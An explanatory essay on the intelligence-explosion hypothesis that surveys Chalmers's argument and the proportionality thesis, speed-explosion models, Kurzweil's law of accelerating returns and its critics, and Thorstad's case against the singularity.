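It follows that AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters. By "before long" Chalmers meant within centuries and by "soon after" within decades, so the conclusion allows several centuries in all, far more than the usual forecasts. Chalmers reports that Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and that Yudkowsky, writing in 1996, expected a singularity by 2021. Chalmers said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, although he thought it more likely than not before 2100. A delay of a hundred years would not weaken his argument, so accepting the argument does not by itself give someone a reason to believe Kurzweil's date of 2045.

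A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Defeaters can be situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources, or motivational, such as a general reluctance to build AI+ or a law against it. Chalmers did not count everything that could prevent a singularity as a defeater, because his conclusion would then be close to the claim that superintelligence will come unless something stops it.

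Chalmers admitted that resource limits blur the definition. If machines know how to design a better successor but cannot get enough electricity to build it, people may disagree about whether the shortage is a defeater or means that the machines never had the capacity. Treating more shortages as defeaters makes his conclusion harder to refute but less useful for predicting what will happen.

Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind. People might decide against building AI+, and AI+ systems might decide that creating successors was not in their own interest. But Vinge argued that every advance in automation gives such a strong economic, military or artistic advantage that a government banning it would only ensure that someone else got it first. When Chalmers discussed the question with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United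 States would not try to prevent AI+, for much the same reason. Rivalry between countries affects whether people will build AI+, but it does not settle whether AI+ systems would want to build anything more intelligent than themselves. Chalmers thought that a single system with a strong wish to do so might be enough if it came first, but that other AI+ systems might restrain it if it came later.

### Why expect AI and AI+ at all?

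Chalmers relied on two arguments for the premise that AI will exist, one from brain emulation and one from evolution. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws. He also argued that people will be able to emulate it within centuries and that the emulation will be an AI.

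Philosophers had already attacked each step of the emulation argument. John Searle and Ned Block argued that an emulation could behave exactly like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers set this objection aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour. This is reasonable here, because a machine that produced correct proofs and good designs would speed up research whether or not it understood them. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose held that no computer of the usual kind can do what a brain does. Chalmers replied that both still regard the brain as a mechanism of some kind, so engineers could build an artificial system that works the same way. The argument fails if something non-physical influences the brain and nobody can reproduce that influence. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness but saw little evidence for this stronger form, though he did not consider the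 matter settled.

The simpler, evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Bostrom and Carl Shulman argued that people cannot infer from their own existence that intelligence evolves easily. Even if it evolved on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who wondered how it evolved would live on one of those planets. Animals that became intelligent separately, such as octopuses, are better evidence, because people could have existed without them. Chalmers accepted that their objection weakened the evolutionary argument, and in 2012 he relied mainly on emulation.

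Chalmers based the step from AI to AI+ on the idea of an extendible method, which is a way of making intelligent systems that can itself be easily improved to make more intelligent ones. He noted that sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because having better sex does not lead to more intelligent babies. Programming is extendible, because programmers can improve almost any program. So are machine learning, in which a system acquires its abilities by training, and artificial evolution, in which engineers vary a population of programs and select the best. If one of these methods produces AI, its makers should be able to extend the method and get AI+ within decades.

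This fits awkwardly with his support for the first premise. Brain emulation is the stronger of his two arguments that AI will exist, but it is not clearly an extendible method. Making an already accurate emulation more accurate yields the same person, not a more intelligent one. Chalmers knew this, and answered that emulated researchers running on fast hardware would help people find a different method that was extendible. That is plausible, but it is an extra step, and emulated researchers might find brains as puzzling as biological researchers do. The problem matters less now than it did in 2010, because today's leading AI systems come from machine learning, which is on his list of extendible methods.

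An opponent could still argue that people are already about as intelligent as anything can be, or that people can create intelligence up to the human level but no higher. Chalmers thought both unlikely. For the first to be true, evolution would have had to stop, by coincidence, at or near the highest intelligence that physics allows.

### The proportionality thesis

The argument from AI+ to AI++ uses Good's recursion, with a minimum gain in intelligence each time. Chalmers called the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and used δ (delta) for the difference in intelligence between them. AI₁ creates AI₂, which creates AI₃, and each is more intelligent than its creator by at least δ. If the series continues, it eventually reaches AI++.

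The cycle of machines designing more intelligent machines continues only if more intelligent systems are also sufficiently better at designing intelligent systems. Chalmers called this assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

Suppose δ is a ratio, and people with an intelligence of 100 create a system with 110. If the thesis holds, a designer that is 10 per cent more intelligent can create something 10 per cent more intelligent than its own creator could, so the next systems have 121, 133 and 146. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, the series passes it at the 49th generation. Now suppose the gains halve each time, as in one of Chalmers's examples, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5. Even if this series continues forever, it never gets more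 than about 21 per cent above the human level. Both series start with the same machine, so an observer who saw only that machine could not tell which series would follow.

The result also depends on the scale of measurement. Steps that multiply intelligence by a constant factor on one scale merely add a constant amount on a logarithmic one, so a critic could make the growth look tame by changing units. Chalmers required a scale that agrees well enough with ordinary judgements of intelligence for a score in the AI++ range to mean something. (He also gave a version of the argument that replaces intelligence with specific abilities, such as programming.)

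He offered three reasons to believe the thesis, or something near it. The first is that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in results. Alan Turing was not vastly more intelligent than an average person, yet he designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad objects, according to *Summary*, a forum post about his paper, that this is a single observation and not evidence of sustained growth. The example also fits the argument imperfectly, because Turing designed computers, not people more intelligent than himself, and the recursion depends on designers of intelligence.

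Next, Chalmers argued that designers can do more than improve a system by small steps, which could leave them stuck at a design that no small change improves. They can also see a promising design that is quite different and go straight to it, which he called "hill-leaping". Finally, the thesis only has to hold for one type of system over a limited number of generations, perhaps a hundred. This makes the argument much harder to refute, because a critic has to show that returns diminish too soon, not just that they must diminish eventually.

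Even if machines' design ability exploded, their ability to do science would not automatically improve with it. Chalmers called this a correlation obstacle, and gave the example of machines that kept getting better at programming but no better at solving scientific or social problems. He thought such machines could probably still build other systems that were good at science. If so, the programming machines might transform medicine only indirectly, through the systems they built, and new treatments would still have to wait for clinical trials.

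### The speed explosion

Chalmers's recursive reasoning about δ establishes only that one system would follow another, and the hundredth might take a thousand years to arrive. In his premises, however, AI++ comes "soon after" AI+. To support that timing, he added that AI+ systems would run on hardware much faster than the brain. This is a separate argument about speed, and it does not require machines to become more intelligent.

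Yudkowsky put it most simply in a 1996 web essay that Chalmers quotes. Suppose that doubling the speed of computers takes a team of designers two years of work. Then AI systems with human ability take over the job, and they run on the computers they are improving. The first doubling takes them two years. They now think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one calendar year, and the next in six months. The total time is

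2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

The tenth doubling takes less than a day and a half and leaves the designers 1,024 times faster than when they started. The twentieth takes about two minutes. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, though by the designers' own reckoning none takes more than two years.

The series assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of work as the last, and that the designers never have to wait for anything that does not speed up with them, such as a factory or an experiment. Neither assumption is about intelligence. The table below changes one assumption at a time.

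| Assumption | First four doublings, in years | Time for ten doublings | Infinite speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers do not speed up (people) | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 years | Never |
| Yudkowsky's series | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years | After 4 years |
| Each doubling takes 50% more work than the last | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | 7.5 years | After 8 years |
| Each doubling takes twice the work of the last | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 years | Never |
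| Each doubling also needs a six-month wait for a factory | 2.5, 1.5, 1, 0.75 | 9 years | Never |

If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, the extra speed only offsets the extra work, and there is no explosion. A fixed six-month wait for a factory with each doubling rules out infinite speed, but ten doublings still take less than half as long as they would take people. Slow factories are therefore an objection to the claim that progress becomes infinitely fast, but not to the claim that it speeds up.

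*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, generalises the point about waiting. It focuses on the generation time, which is the length of one loop in which a system helps to build its successor. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, growth never becomes infinite at a finite date, no matter how large each improvement is. For that to happen, the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many loops take a finite total time. Loops that take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to more than any number of years, so only finitely many fit before any given date. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total is two years, and growth would become infinite even if each loop added only the same modest amount.

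*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers it highly unlikely that anyone could bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero, because new chips take time to produce and new models take time to train. It also notes that Moore's law has needed more and more labour and capital to keep going, which conflicts with the assumption that each doubling takes the same amount of work. But growth with a fixed generation time can still be faster than any exponential without ever becoming infinite, and the paper treats such growth as the default. A system that improves its own training process has to wait for training runs and tests, but not for new chips.

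Chalmers credited the argument for a speed explosion to Solomonoff, whose model is more cautious than Yudkowsky's series, since its artificial researchers need not think any faster than people. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, stated it in two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the research community, with the human community counting as 1, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is the rate of spending. In the first equation, the community grows as fast as money can buy computing for it. In the second, a larger community makes computing cheaper more quickly. He chose A so that a community of constant size 1 would halve the cost of computing every four years, which he believed was the rate in 1985.

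With R at 0.1, this gives the eleven-year wait that Sandberg reported. Solving the equations shows that growth is slow for most of that time. The community takes a little over five years to double. It reaches ten times its original size only about fourteen months before it becomes infinite, and a hundred times only about six weeks before.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, but he thought the community was very likely to grow a hundredfold within the eleven years. To illustrate this, he listed the main novelties of the previous century, including relativity, aeroplanes, fission power, lasers and computers, and asked readers to imagine meeting them all in one year. The comparison assumes that a hundred times as many researchers would make discoveries a hundred times as fast. He suggested in an afterthought that they might do even better, because parts of one large machine could share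 ideas more fully than people can in words. He did not discuss whether many of them might instead duplicate one another's work.

Speed and intelligence could also grow together. Chalmers imagined a series of systems, each taking two years of its own time to create a successor twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. Both speed and intelligence would exceed any finite level within four calendar years. He acknowledged that physical limits rule this out, but saw no sign that human brains are anywhere near those limits.

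### The 2012 symposium

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on Chalmers's article, and he answered them in 2012. Chalmers counted seven authors as wholehearted sceptics, but he thought only three of these engaged with his premises in any detail. Most of the others argued, as Heylighen did, that intelligence requires more than information processing. Chalmers again replied that engineers could supply whatever else it requires.

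Prinz (2013), in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, objected that the argument proves "both too much and too little". It proves too much because, if the reasoning were right, a singularity should already have happened. Prinz drew on Bostrom's simulation argument, according to which advanced civilisations would run so many simulated worlds that most minds would be simulated. People would then probably be living in a simulation made by superintelligent beings, who would destroy them before they could create a rival. Chalmers answered that scientists usually leave simulations running and look only at the results, so the creators might never notice. Even if Prinz is right, he has described a defeater, something that would prevent a singularity, and has not shown that any of the argument's premises is false.

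The AI researcher Drew McDermott disputed the premises. He pointed out that a series of ever smaller increases can approach a limit, as when each gain is half the previous one. Chalmers replied that he had ruled this out by definition, since each system in his series exceeds the last by at least δ. The reply is correct but settles very little, because the dispute is over whether any such series will exist. McDermott also argued that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answered this better, noting that he used extendible methods only for the step from AI to AI+, which needs only a small extension, and that later systems would find new methods.

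McDermott (2012) also expressed his doubts mathematically, in *Theorem (informal statement): There are no “extendible methods” in David Chalmers’s sense*. He allowed one exception, that P = NP. This unproved equation means, roughly, that if a computer can check the solution to a problem quickly, it can also find one quickly. Most computer scientists think it is false. If they are right, some problems become hopelessly hard as they get larger, even for a superintelligence. But those problems are also hopelessly hard for mice and people, and people are still far more intelligent than mice. A limit on what any mind can do in the worst case therefore leaves room for a large gap between human minds and the best possible ones.

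Chalmers argued that even if the gap in intelligence turned out to be small, speed could put a machine far beyond people without any single thought of its being beyond them. His example was a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. The example supports him less than it seems to, because the project spent much of its time and most of its money on plants to produce uranium and plutonium. A being that did all the project's thinking in a second would still have had to build those plants.

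Daniel Dennett thought that any measure of intelligence people devised would be too human-centred to be accurate. Chalmers answered that a human-centred measure would at least capture something people care about, so an intelligence explosion on that measure would still matter. Dennett did not say which premise he rejected. He was ruder later, in *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (Dennett, 2015), where he compared the idea to a story that combines a little scientific plausibility with a punch line that makes people shudder. That may explain why the idea spread, but true stories can spread for the same reason.

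### Can a machine exceed its designer?

A much older objection would stop the argument before it reached AI+. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer planned by Charles Babbage, could do only what people knew how to order it to do. If a machine contains nothing but its designer's instructions, it is hard to see how it could be more intelligent than the designer. In 1952 the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. He concluded that it could if it generated variations at random and kept the ones that worked, much as natural selection does.

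Ashby turned out to be right about chess. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, which none of the engineers who built it could have done. The objection that a machine cannot outdo its designer therefore fails as a general rule. But the recursion requires machines to outdo their designers specifically at designing, and Deep Blue could not have designed a chess computer at all.

In the symposium, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander came closest to this narrower worry. He argued that people would need complete knowledge of their own minds before they could design a system more intelligent than themselves. Chalmers replied that they could copy a brain without understanding it, or use machine learning or artificial evolution, which might reach intelligence by a different route. Copying helps only with human-level AI, since a copied brain is no more intelligent than the original. Learning and evolution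 are the better reply. Parents, after all, sometimes have children more intelligent than they are without knowing anything about how brains develop.

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord gave a more technical version. Computer scientists sort machines by the kinds of problem they can solve in principle, and every ordinary computer belongs to the same class as Turing's idealised machine. Bringsjord argued that a machine in this class can never create one in a higher class, so AI could never lead to AI++. Chalmers answered that AI++ need not belong to a higher class. If human minds are in Turing's class, that class presumably includes the minds of mice and apes as well as Einstein's, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think that people are near the top of it. Chalmers added that if processes of a higher class exist in nature, a computer that can manipulate the outside world might be able to build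 a machine that uses them.

### Superteachers

One of the responses Chalmers found most interesting came from a teacher in the audience at a talk he gave in Berkeley. It suggests a parody of Good's argument. A superteacher is someone we can teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow.

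The parody has the same form as the original argument, yet nobody expects a teaching explosion. Chalmers suggested where the parody fails. A teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and the capacity of the pupils' brains will limit what even a wonderful teacher can do. The proportionality thesis is therefore probably false for teaching. Defenders of the intelligence explosion can reply that AI designers, unlike teachers, can replace the brain as well as instruct it. This difference removes one known cause of diminishing returns, but there may be others.

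Chalmers thought his argument might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he expressed "mild disappointment" that none of the 26 commentaries focused on it. This is slightly unfair to Aleksander, who according to Awret argued that increases in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design capacity. But neither side had much evidence. Testing the thesis would require measuring how much each generation of AI systems contributed to the design of the next, and in 2012 nobody had such a series of systems to study.

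## Does the history of technology point to a handover?

While Good and Chalmers reasoned about what a hypothetical intelligent machine could do, Kurzweil relied on the long record of technologies getting faster and cheaper. He thought this record followed a "law of accelerating returns", under which evolution and technology speed up exponentially because each stage supplies tools for the next. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he holds that this trend makes the Singularity inevitable. If he is right, people can predict a handover without knowing how a mind designs a better mind.

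### Two feedback loops

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, described two feedback loops. In the first, engineers use the products of one stage to make the next, such as using existing computers to design new ones. In the second, success attracts money. Companies spend more on computing as it gets cheaper, so the rate of growth itself rises. Kurzweil applied similar reasoning to living things, arguing that the appearance of DNA made natural selection faster and more powerful.

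Ray Kurzweil estimated that the rate of technical progress was doubling about every ten years, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. A steady doubling every ten years gives a little under 15,000, so he seems to have assumed that the doubling time also shrinks. Both totals are hard to check because he gives no unit for measuring a year's progress.

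Kurzweil accepted that no single method improves forever. Each one follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. But he argued that as one method nears its limit, people find another, and growth continues. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe the result as a "cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the one before, which together form an exponential.

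### Computing before the chip

Kurzweil's best evidence comes from computing. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits, which date from about 1958, but he plotted how much computing speed $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The earliest used electromechanical parts, and later ones used relays, then vacuum tubes, separate transistors and finally integrated circuits. Computing kept getting cheaper through all four changes.

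It also got cheaper at a rising rate. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by 2001. Kurzweil explained this with a small model. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, V the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and N the amount that people spend on computing. His assumptions amount to

V = aW

dW/dt = bNV

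where a and b are constants. If spending stays the same, knowledge grows by a constant percentage each year, which is an ordinary exponential. If spending grows exponentially, that percentage grows exponentially too, and the result is a double exponential. (The solution printed in the essay contains a slip. It simplifies to an exponential of t², whose growth rate rises by only a fixed amount each year. Solved correctly, his equations do give a double exponential.)

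The curve he fitted to the data implies a doubling time of about four years in 1900, fourteen months in 2000 and eight months in 2050. From 2000 onwards, however, he counted a simpler kind of calculation, which he expected brain simulations to use and took to be at least a hundred times cheaper. He estimated that this switch was worth about six years of progress.

### From calculations to intelligence

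Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying a hundred billion neurons by a thousand connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. On his curve, $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023, and as much as the whole human race, counted as ten billion people, around 2049.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) used a similar calculation to date the Singularity to 2045. He rounded the brain's power to 10¹⁶ calculations a second and expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶, the total for all human brains, by the mid-2040s. He also expected people to spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, a billion times that amount, so one year's new machines would have a billion times the computing power of all human brains.

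Kurzweil's date for the singularity depends little on his estimate of the brain's computing power. If matching the brain takes a thousand times more computing than he thought, computing has to double ten more times, which takes ten years at one doubling a year. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he lowered the estimate to about 10¹⁴, a hundredth of the 2005 figure. At the same pace, that would bring the date forward by less than seven years, but he kept it at 2045.

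Piekniewski (2024), in *Singularity missed*, accepts the computing curve but questions the labels that equate points on it with the brains of various animals. Moving a label a few years along the curve can correct a wrong estimate of how many calculations a brain performs, but it does not help if a machine can match that number and still lack the animal's abilities. Kurzweil himself called computing capacity "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level ability, so his arithmetic gives at most a date by which the hardware will be cheap enough.

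### The countdown chart

Kurzweil applied the law far beyond computing in a chart called *Countdown to Singularity*. For each great step from the origin of life to the personal computer, the chart plots the number of years until the next step against the number of years since the step occurred. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line. The gap between steps shrinks from two billion years, between the first life and complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

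The biologist PZ Myers objected in 2009 that Kurzweil had picked the events to fit the trend. The biological part of the chart follows human ancestry, with separate points for mammals, primates and early humans. Myers pointed out that someone could divide the ancestry of cows in a similar way, and cows would then keep pace with primates for most of the chart. A lineage can therefore show most of the pattern without approaching a singularity.

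In 2005, Kurzweil had already answered the charge that he chose the events to suit himself. He combined fifteen lists of key events, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend. The physicist Theodore Modis, who later became one of his main critics, had grouped the events into 28 milestones, which also showed the trend. The lists are not entirely independent, since two of the fifteen are by Modis.

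The compilers might still all share a bias toward recent events. Suppose a list has five events from between a million and 100,000 years ago, five from between 100,000 and 10,000 years ago, and so on, with the events evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The gap between each event and the next is then always about 37 per cent of the time between the earlier event and the present, so the points form a straight line on the chart. People asked to list important news might similarly name five stories from the past month, five from the rest of the year and five from the rest of the decade, even if news arrived at a constant rate. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber found apparent acceleration in notable events but warned that differences in how people remember recent and distant events might have created it. Technology has certainly changed faster since 1800 than it did in the Stone Age, but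 a straight line on this chart is weak evidence of a law of acceleration.

Kevin Drum (2005), in *The Singularity*, agreed with most of Kurzweil's argument but raised a different problem. Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before Kurzweil's book came out. When Drum extended the line to 2005, it put major inventions about a week apart.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, explained why. Because the horizontal axis measures time back from the present, the events always crowd together at the moment when someone draws the chart. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn one in 1800, Kelly wrote, it would have shown a singularity in 1800. (Franklin had died ten years earlier, but anyone else would do.)

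Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" because the chart's time axis is logarithmic and cannot show the future. He said the chart was meant only to show that change had sped up in the past, and that forecasts need an ordinary time axis. This is a good reply to Drum, but in making it he concedes Kelly's main point. Despite its title, the chart cannot serve as a countdown, so Kurzweil's date for the Singularity has to rest on his other charts, especially those about computing.

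### Knees and S-curves

Those charts raise a difficulty of their own. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. Modis and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that exponential curves have no knee. The reason is a line of algebra:

2^(t+k) = 2^k × 2^t

A plot of 2^t from year 0 to year 10 looks flat until about year 7 and then shoots up to 1,024. A plot from year 10 to year 20, with the vertical axis rescaled to fit, looks the same, with the knee at about year 17. The steep part of the first plot is now too small to see. The plots match because moving along the curve by k years has exactly the same effect as multiplying its height by 2^k. The apparent knee therefore depends on which years are plotted, and it will be near the right-hand edge of any such plot.

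Kurzweil agreed that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" but argued that its effects vary along the curve. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, another eightfold increase, from 10 million to 80 million, changed the world. A knee can therefore exist in this sense, but it depends on a threshold outside the curve, such as the number of people who might go online. For machine intelligence the threshold would be the computing power of the brain, so the knee adds nothing to the estimate that Piekniewski questioned.

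Kurzweil's parable of exponential growth also shows how such growth can reach a limit. The owner of a lake goes on holiday when lily pads cover less than 1 per cent of it, and returns a few weeks later to find that seven more doublings have covered it completely. The lily pads then cannot spread any further. Modis argued that real growth processes also level off, following S-curves whose early part people mistake for an exponential. The table compares a quantity that doubles every year with one that starts out the same way but has a ceiling of 1,000.

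| Year | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

For the first five years, the exponential and the S-curve differ by about 3 per cent, less than the error in most historical data, so a forecaster cannot tell from a good fit to the past which curve a process is following. By year 15, the exponential is more than thirty times larger. Modis estimated that if a process follows an S-curve, a quantity at the apparent knee can grow only about another hundredfold.

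Kurzweil replies that technologies advance in a cascade, with a new S-curve beginning as the old one flattens. *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), a student summary of Modis's argument, includes the example of oil production, which partly supports Kurzweil. American output peaked in 1970, as an S-curve would suggest, but hydraulic fracturing took it to new records from 2018. Those records were only modestly above the old peak and far below the earlier exponential trend, so a new S-curve may begin without restoring the former rate of growth.

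Computing did better, with four successful changes of technology in the twentieth century. But *Review of Kurzweil The Singularity Is Near* complains that Kurzweil chose examples that suited him and ignored the many technologies that did not follow his law. Airliners, for instance, fly no faster today than they did in the 1960s. Kurzweil said the law applies to all technology but can be measured most precisely in information technologies. If it holds reliably only for them, it is a poor guide to the pace of progress in medicine or energy, except where a lack of cheap computing is holding those fields back.

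### Counting inventions

Other critics denied that innovation was still accelerating. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist working for the US Navy, took about 7,200 innovations from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. He reported in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005) that the rate per person had peaked in 1873 and fallen since.

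Kurzweil objected that Huebner's list was arbitrary and did not measure innovation, a reasonable complaint that applies equally to Kurzweil's own fifteen lists. Huebner's decision to divide by population matters more, because the world's population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005. The yearly total of innovations could have doubled while the rate per person fell by more than half. Huebner's result is therefore compatible with faster progress overall, though it suggests that much of the speed came from having more people. It leaves open whether each advance now takes more research effort than the last.

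Modis returned to the question in 2021 with his own milestones. He wrote that if the trend had continued, the previous twenty years should have produced about five breakthroughs as important as nuclear energy, the transistor, the structure of DNA or the Internet, but he found none.

This is a better test than arguing about the shape of old curves, because it compares a prediction with what happened next. But people often take decades to recognise how important an invention is, so any list will show too few recent ones. Modis was writing before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Some readers would now add large language models to the list, but that would still leave four milestones missing. Since ChatGPT appeared, Hofstadter has come to expect dramatic change in the near future, but the algebra about knees still holds.

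### Was long-run growth hyperbolic?

The countdown chart also gives reason to doubt that the history is exponential. If the wait for the next event is always a fixed fraction of the time left before some date, growth is hyperbolic and reaches a singularity in finite time, as in von Foerster's population equation.

The Russian social scientist Andrey Korotayev reanalysed Modis's milestones in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018). He found that their pace closely fitted a hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2029. On this curve the pace doubles whenever the remaining time halves, so it would have doubled between 1829 and 1929, again by 1979, and again by 2004. Korotayev interpreted 2029 as an inflexion point after which growth slows, and did not expect the pace to become infinite.

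The precise date deserves little trust because, as Kelly's argument suggests, a list that becomes crowded near the time of its writing will tend to place a singularity soon afterwards. People were also predicting precise dates before computers existed. Fisher and Severini recount that the historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, based on how quickly coal production doubled. He later extended the law to thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

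The usual explanation for hyperbolic growth is more useful than the date. More people have more ideas, better ideas let farmers feed more people, and those people have still more ideas. Korotayev and others modeled this loop. The loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children, and population fell below von Foerster's curve.

Believers in the Singularity can also use this history. If machines could do research, money could buy more researchers without anyone having more children, and the old loop could start again. This is essentially Solomonoff's model. On this account, the case for renewed acceleration depends on the handover, and past acceleration is no evidence that the handover will occur.

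Robin Hanson interpreted the same history as a few separate periods of exponential growth. By his estimates, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years among farmers and every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution. If machine intelligence brought another jump of similar size, output would double at least every three months and perhaps every week. But Hanson had only two jumps to generalise from, and neither came from replacing people as inventors. Economic historians also have little more than rough guesses about the distant past, so it is hard to tell a hyperbola from a few exponentials in a row.

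### Who does the inventing?

Even if Kurzweil's computing trend holds exactly and $1,000 buys as much calculation as every human brain combined, people might still do the inventing with these cheap computers. His charts show when inventions appeared and what machines cost, but not who had the ideas. To predict a handover, Kurzweil must also assume that people or machines will find software that can use cheap calculation to do the parts of research that people now do.

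His model assumes this. In the equation dW/dt = bNV, knowledge grows in proportion to the total amount of computing, and no term represents people. Yet the data begin around 1900, and the curve rose even when machines could tabulate a census but not design anything, and human engineers did all the inventing. Because computers did not produce knowledge by themselves for most of the twentieth century, the curve's good fit to that period cannot show that they do.

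Kurzweil defends the premise elsewhere, partly by arguing, in a way close to Vinge's analogy with evolution, that a handover has happened before, from natural selection to human technology. He expects the next one to be from biological thinking to a mixture of biological and machine thinking. A single precedent is weak evidence, but it shows that the leading source of new designs can change, and that the old source doesn't have to understand the new one.

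He also sees the change under way in computer design. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he observed that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, whereas computers now work out many details of their successors, which automated factories build. He expected progress to accelerate further once technology "takes full control of its own progression". The examples show machines doing more of the work, but not choosing what to build.

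His main defence concerns software. In 2005 he proposed to develop it by reverse-engineering the brain, working out how each region operates and writing programs that do the same. At the time, researchers had models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year. He expected neuroscientists to understand every region in detail within two decades, but they still do not.

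Kurzweil argued that the task was manageable because the human genome contains the brain's design and compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes, so the design must be about a billion times simpler than the finished brain. The genome's size does limit how much inherited information a brain requires. But a genome builds a brain only inside a living embryo, through chemistry that it does not specify, and the brain then learns for years. Even a short design can be very hard to work out from the finished brain. The neuroscientist David Linden added that Kurzweil confused collecting data with understanding it. He argued that data about the brain may grow exponentially, while insight grows only steadily.

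Kurzweil thought that once software reached human level, machines would "necessarily soar past it". They could copy a skill to billions of other machines in seconds, whereas each person has to learn a skill such as French from the beginning. Electronic signals also travel at least three million times faster than those in the brain. These are good reasons to expect that machines able to do research would do a great deal of it, but they apply only after someone has developed human-level software.

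By 2024 Kurzweil had shifted his emphasis from copying the brain to deep learning, in which large networks of simple units learn from examples. Engineers used this method to build systems that write, program and solve mathematical problems, and did so without first mapping the brain region by region. The trend he described mattered because cheaper computing made the training affordable. But the support for his premise comes from what those systems can do, which nobody could have predicted from computing prices.

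## Would each improvement make the next one harder?

Chalmers had hoped that his critics would concentrate on the proportionality thesis, his assumption that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing others. David Thorstad later did so in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He accepted for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputed believers' expectation that growth would then keep accelerating until machines are hundreds of times more intelligent than people.

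He gave five reasons for doubt:

- Sustained, accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim, so it needs unusually strong evidence.
- Good ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones.
- A single slow step, or bottleneck, can hold back an entire process.
- Physical laws and scarce resources eventually stop any method of improvement.
- Intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

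The faster believers expect intelligence to grow, the more evidence they need. An intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

Bottlenecks and physical limits exist, but that doesn't settle how far growth will go before it stops. Thorstad points out that if nine tenths of a program's steps can become faster and the rest cannot, the whole program can become at most ten times faster. But a research laboratory working ten times faster would make a decade of progress in a year. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom and cannot shrink much further, but people can build more chips or write better programs. Most of the dispute is therefore about how quickly ideas get harder to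 find, and whether more computing makes machines much better at research.

### Eighteen times the researchers

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The easiest fish to catch go first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty drugs that American regulators approved, but by the 2000s the same amount led to less than one.

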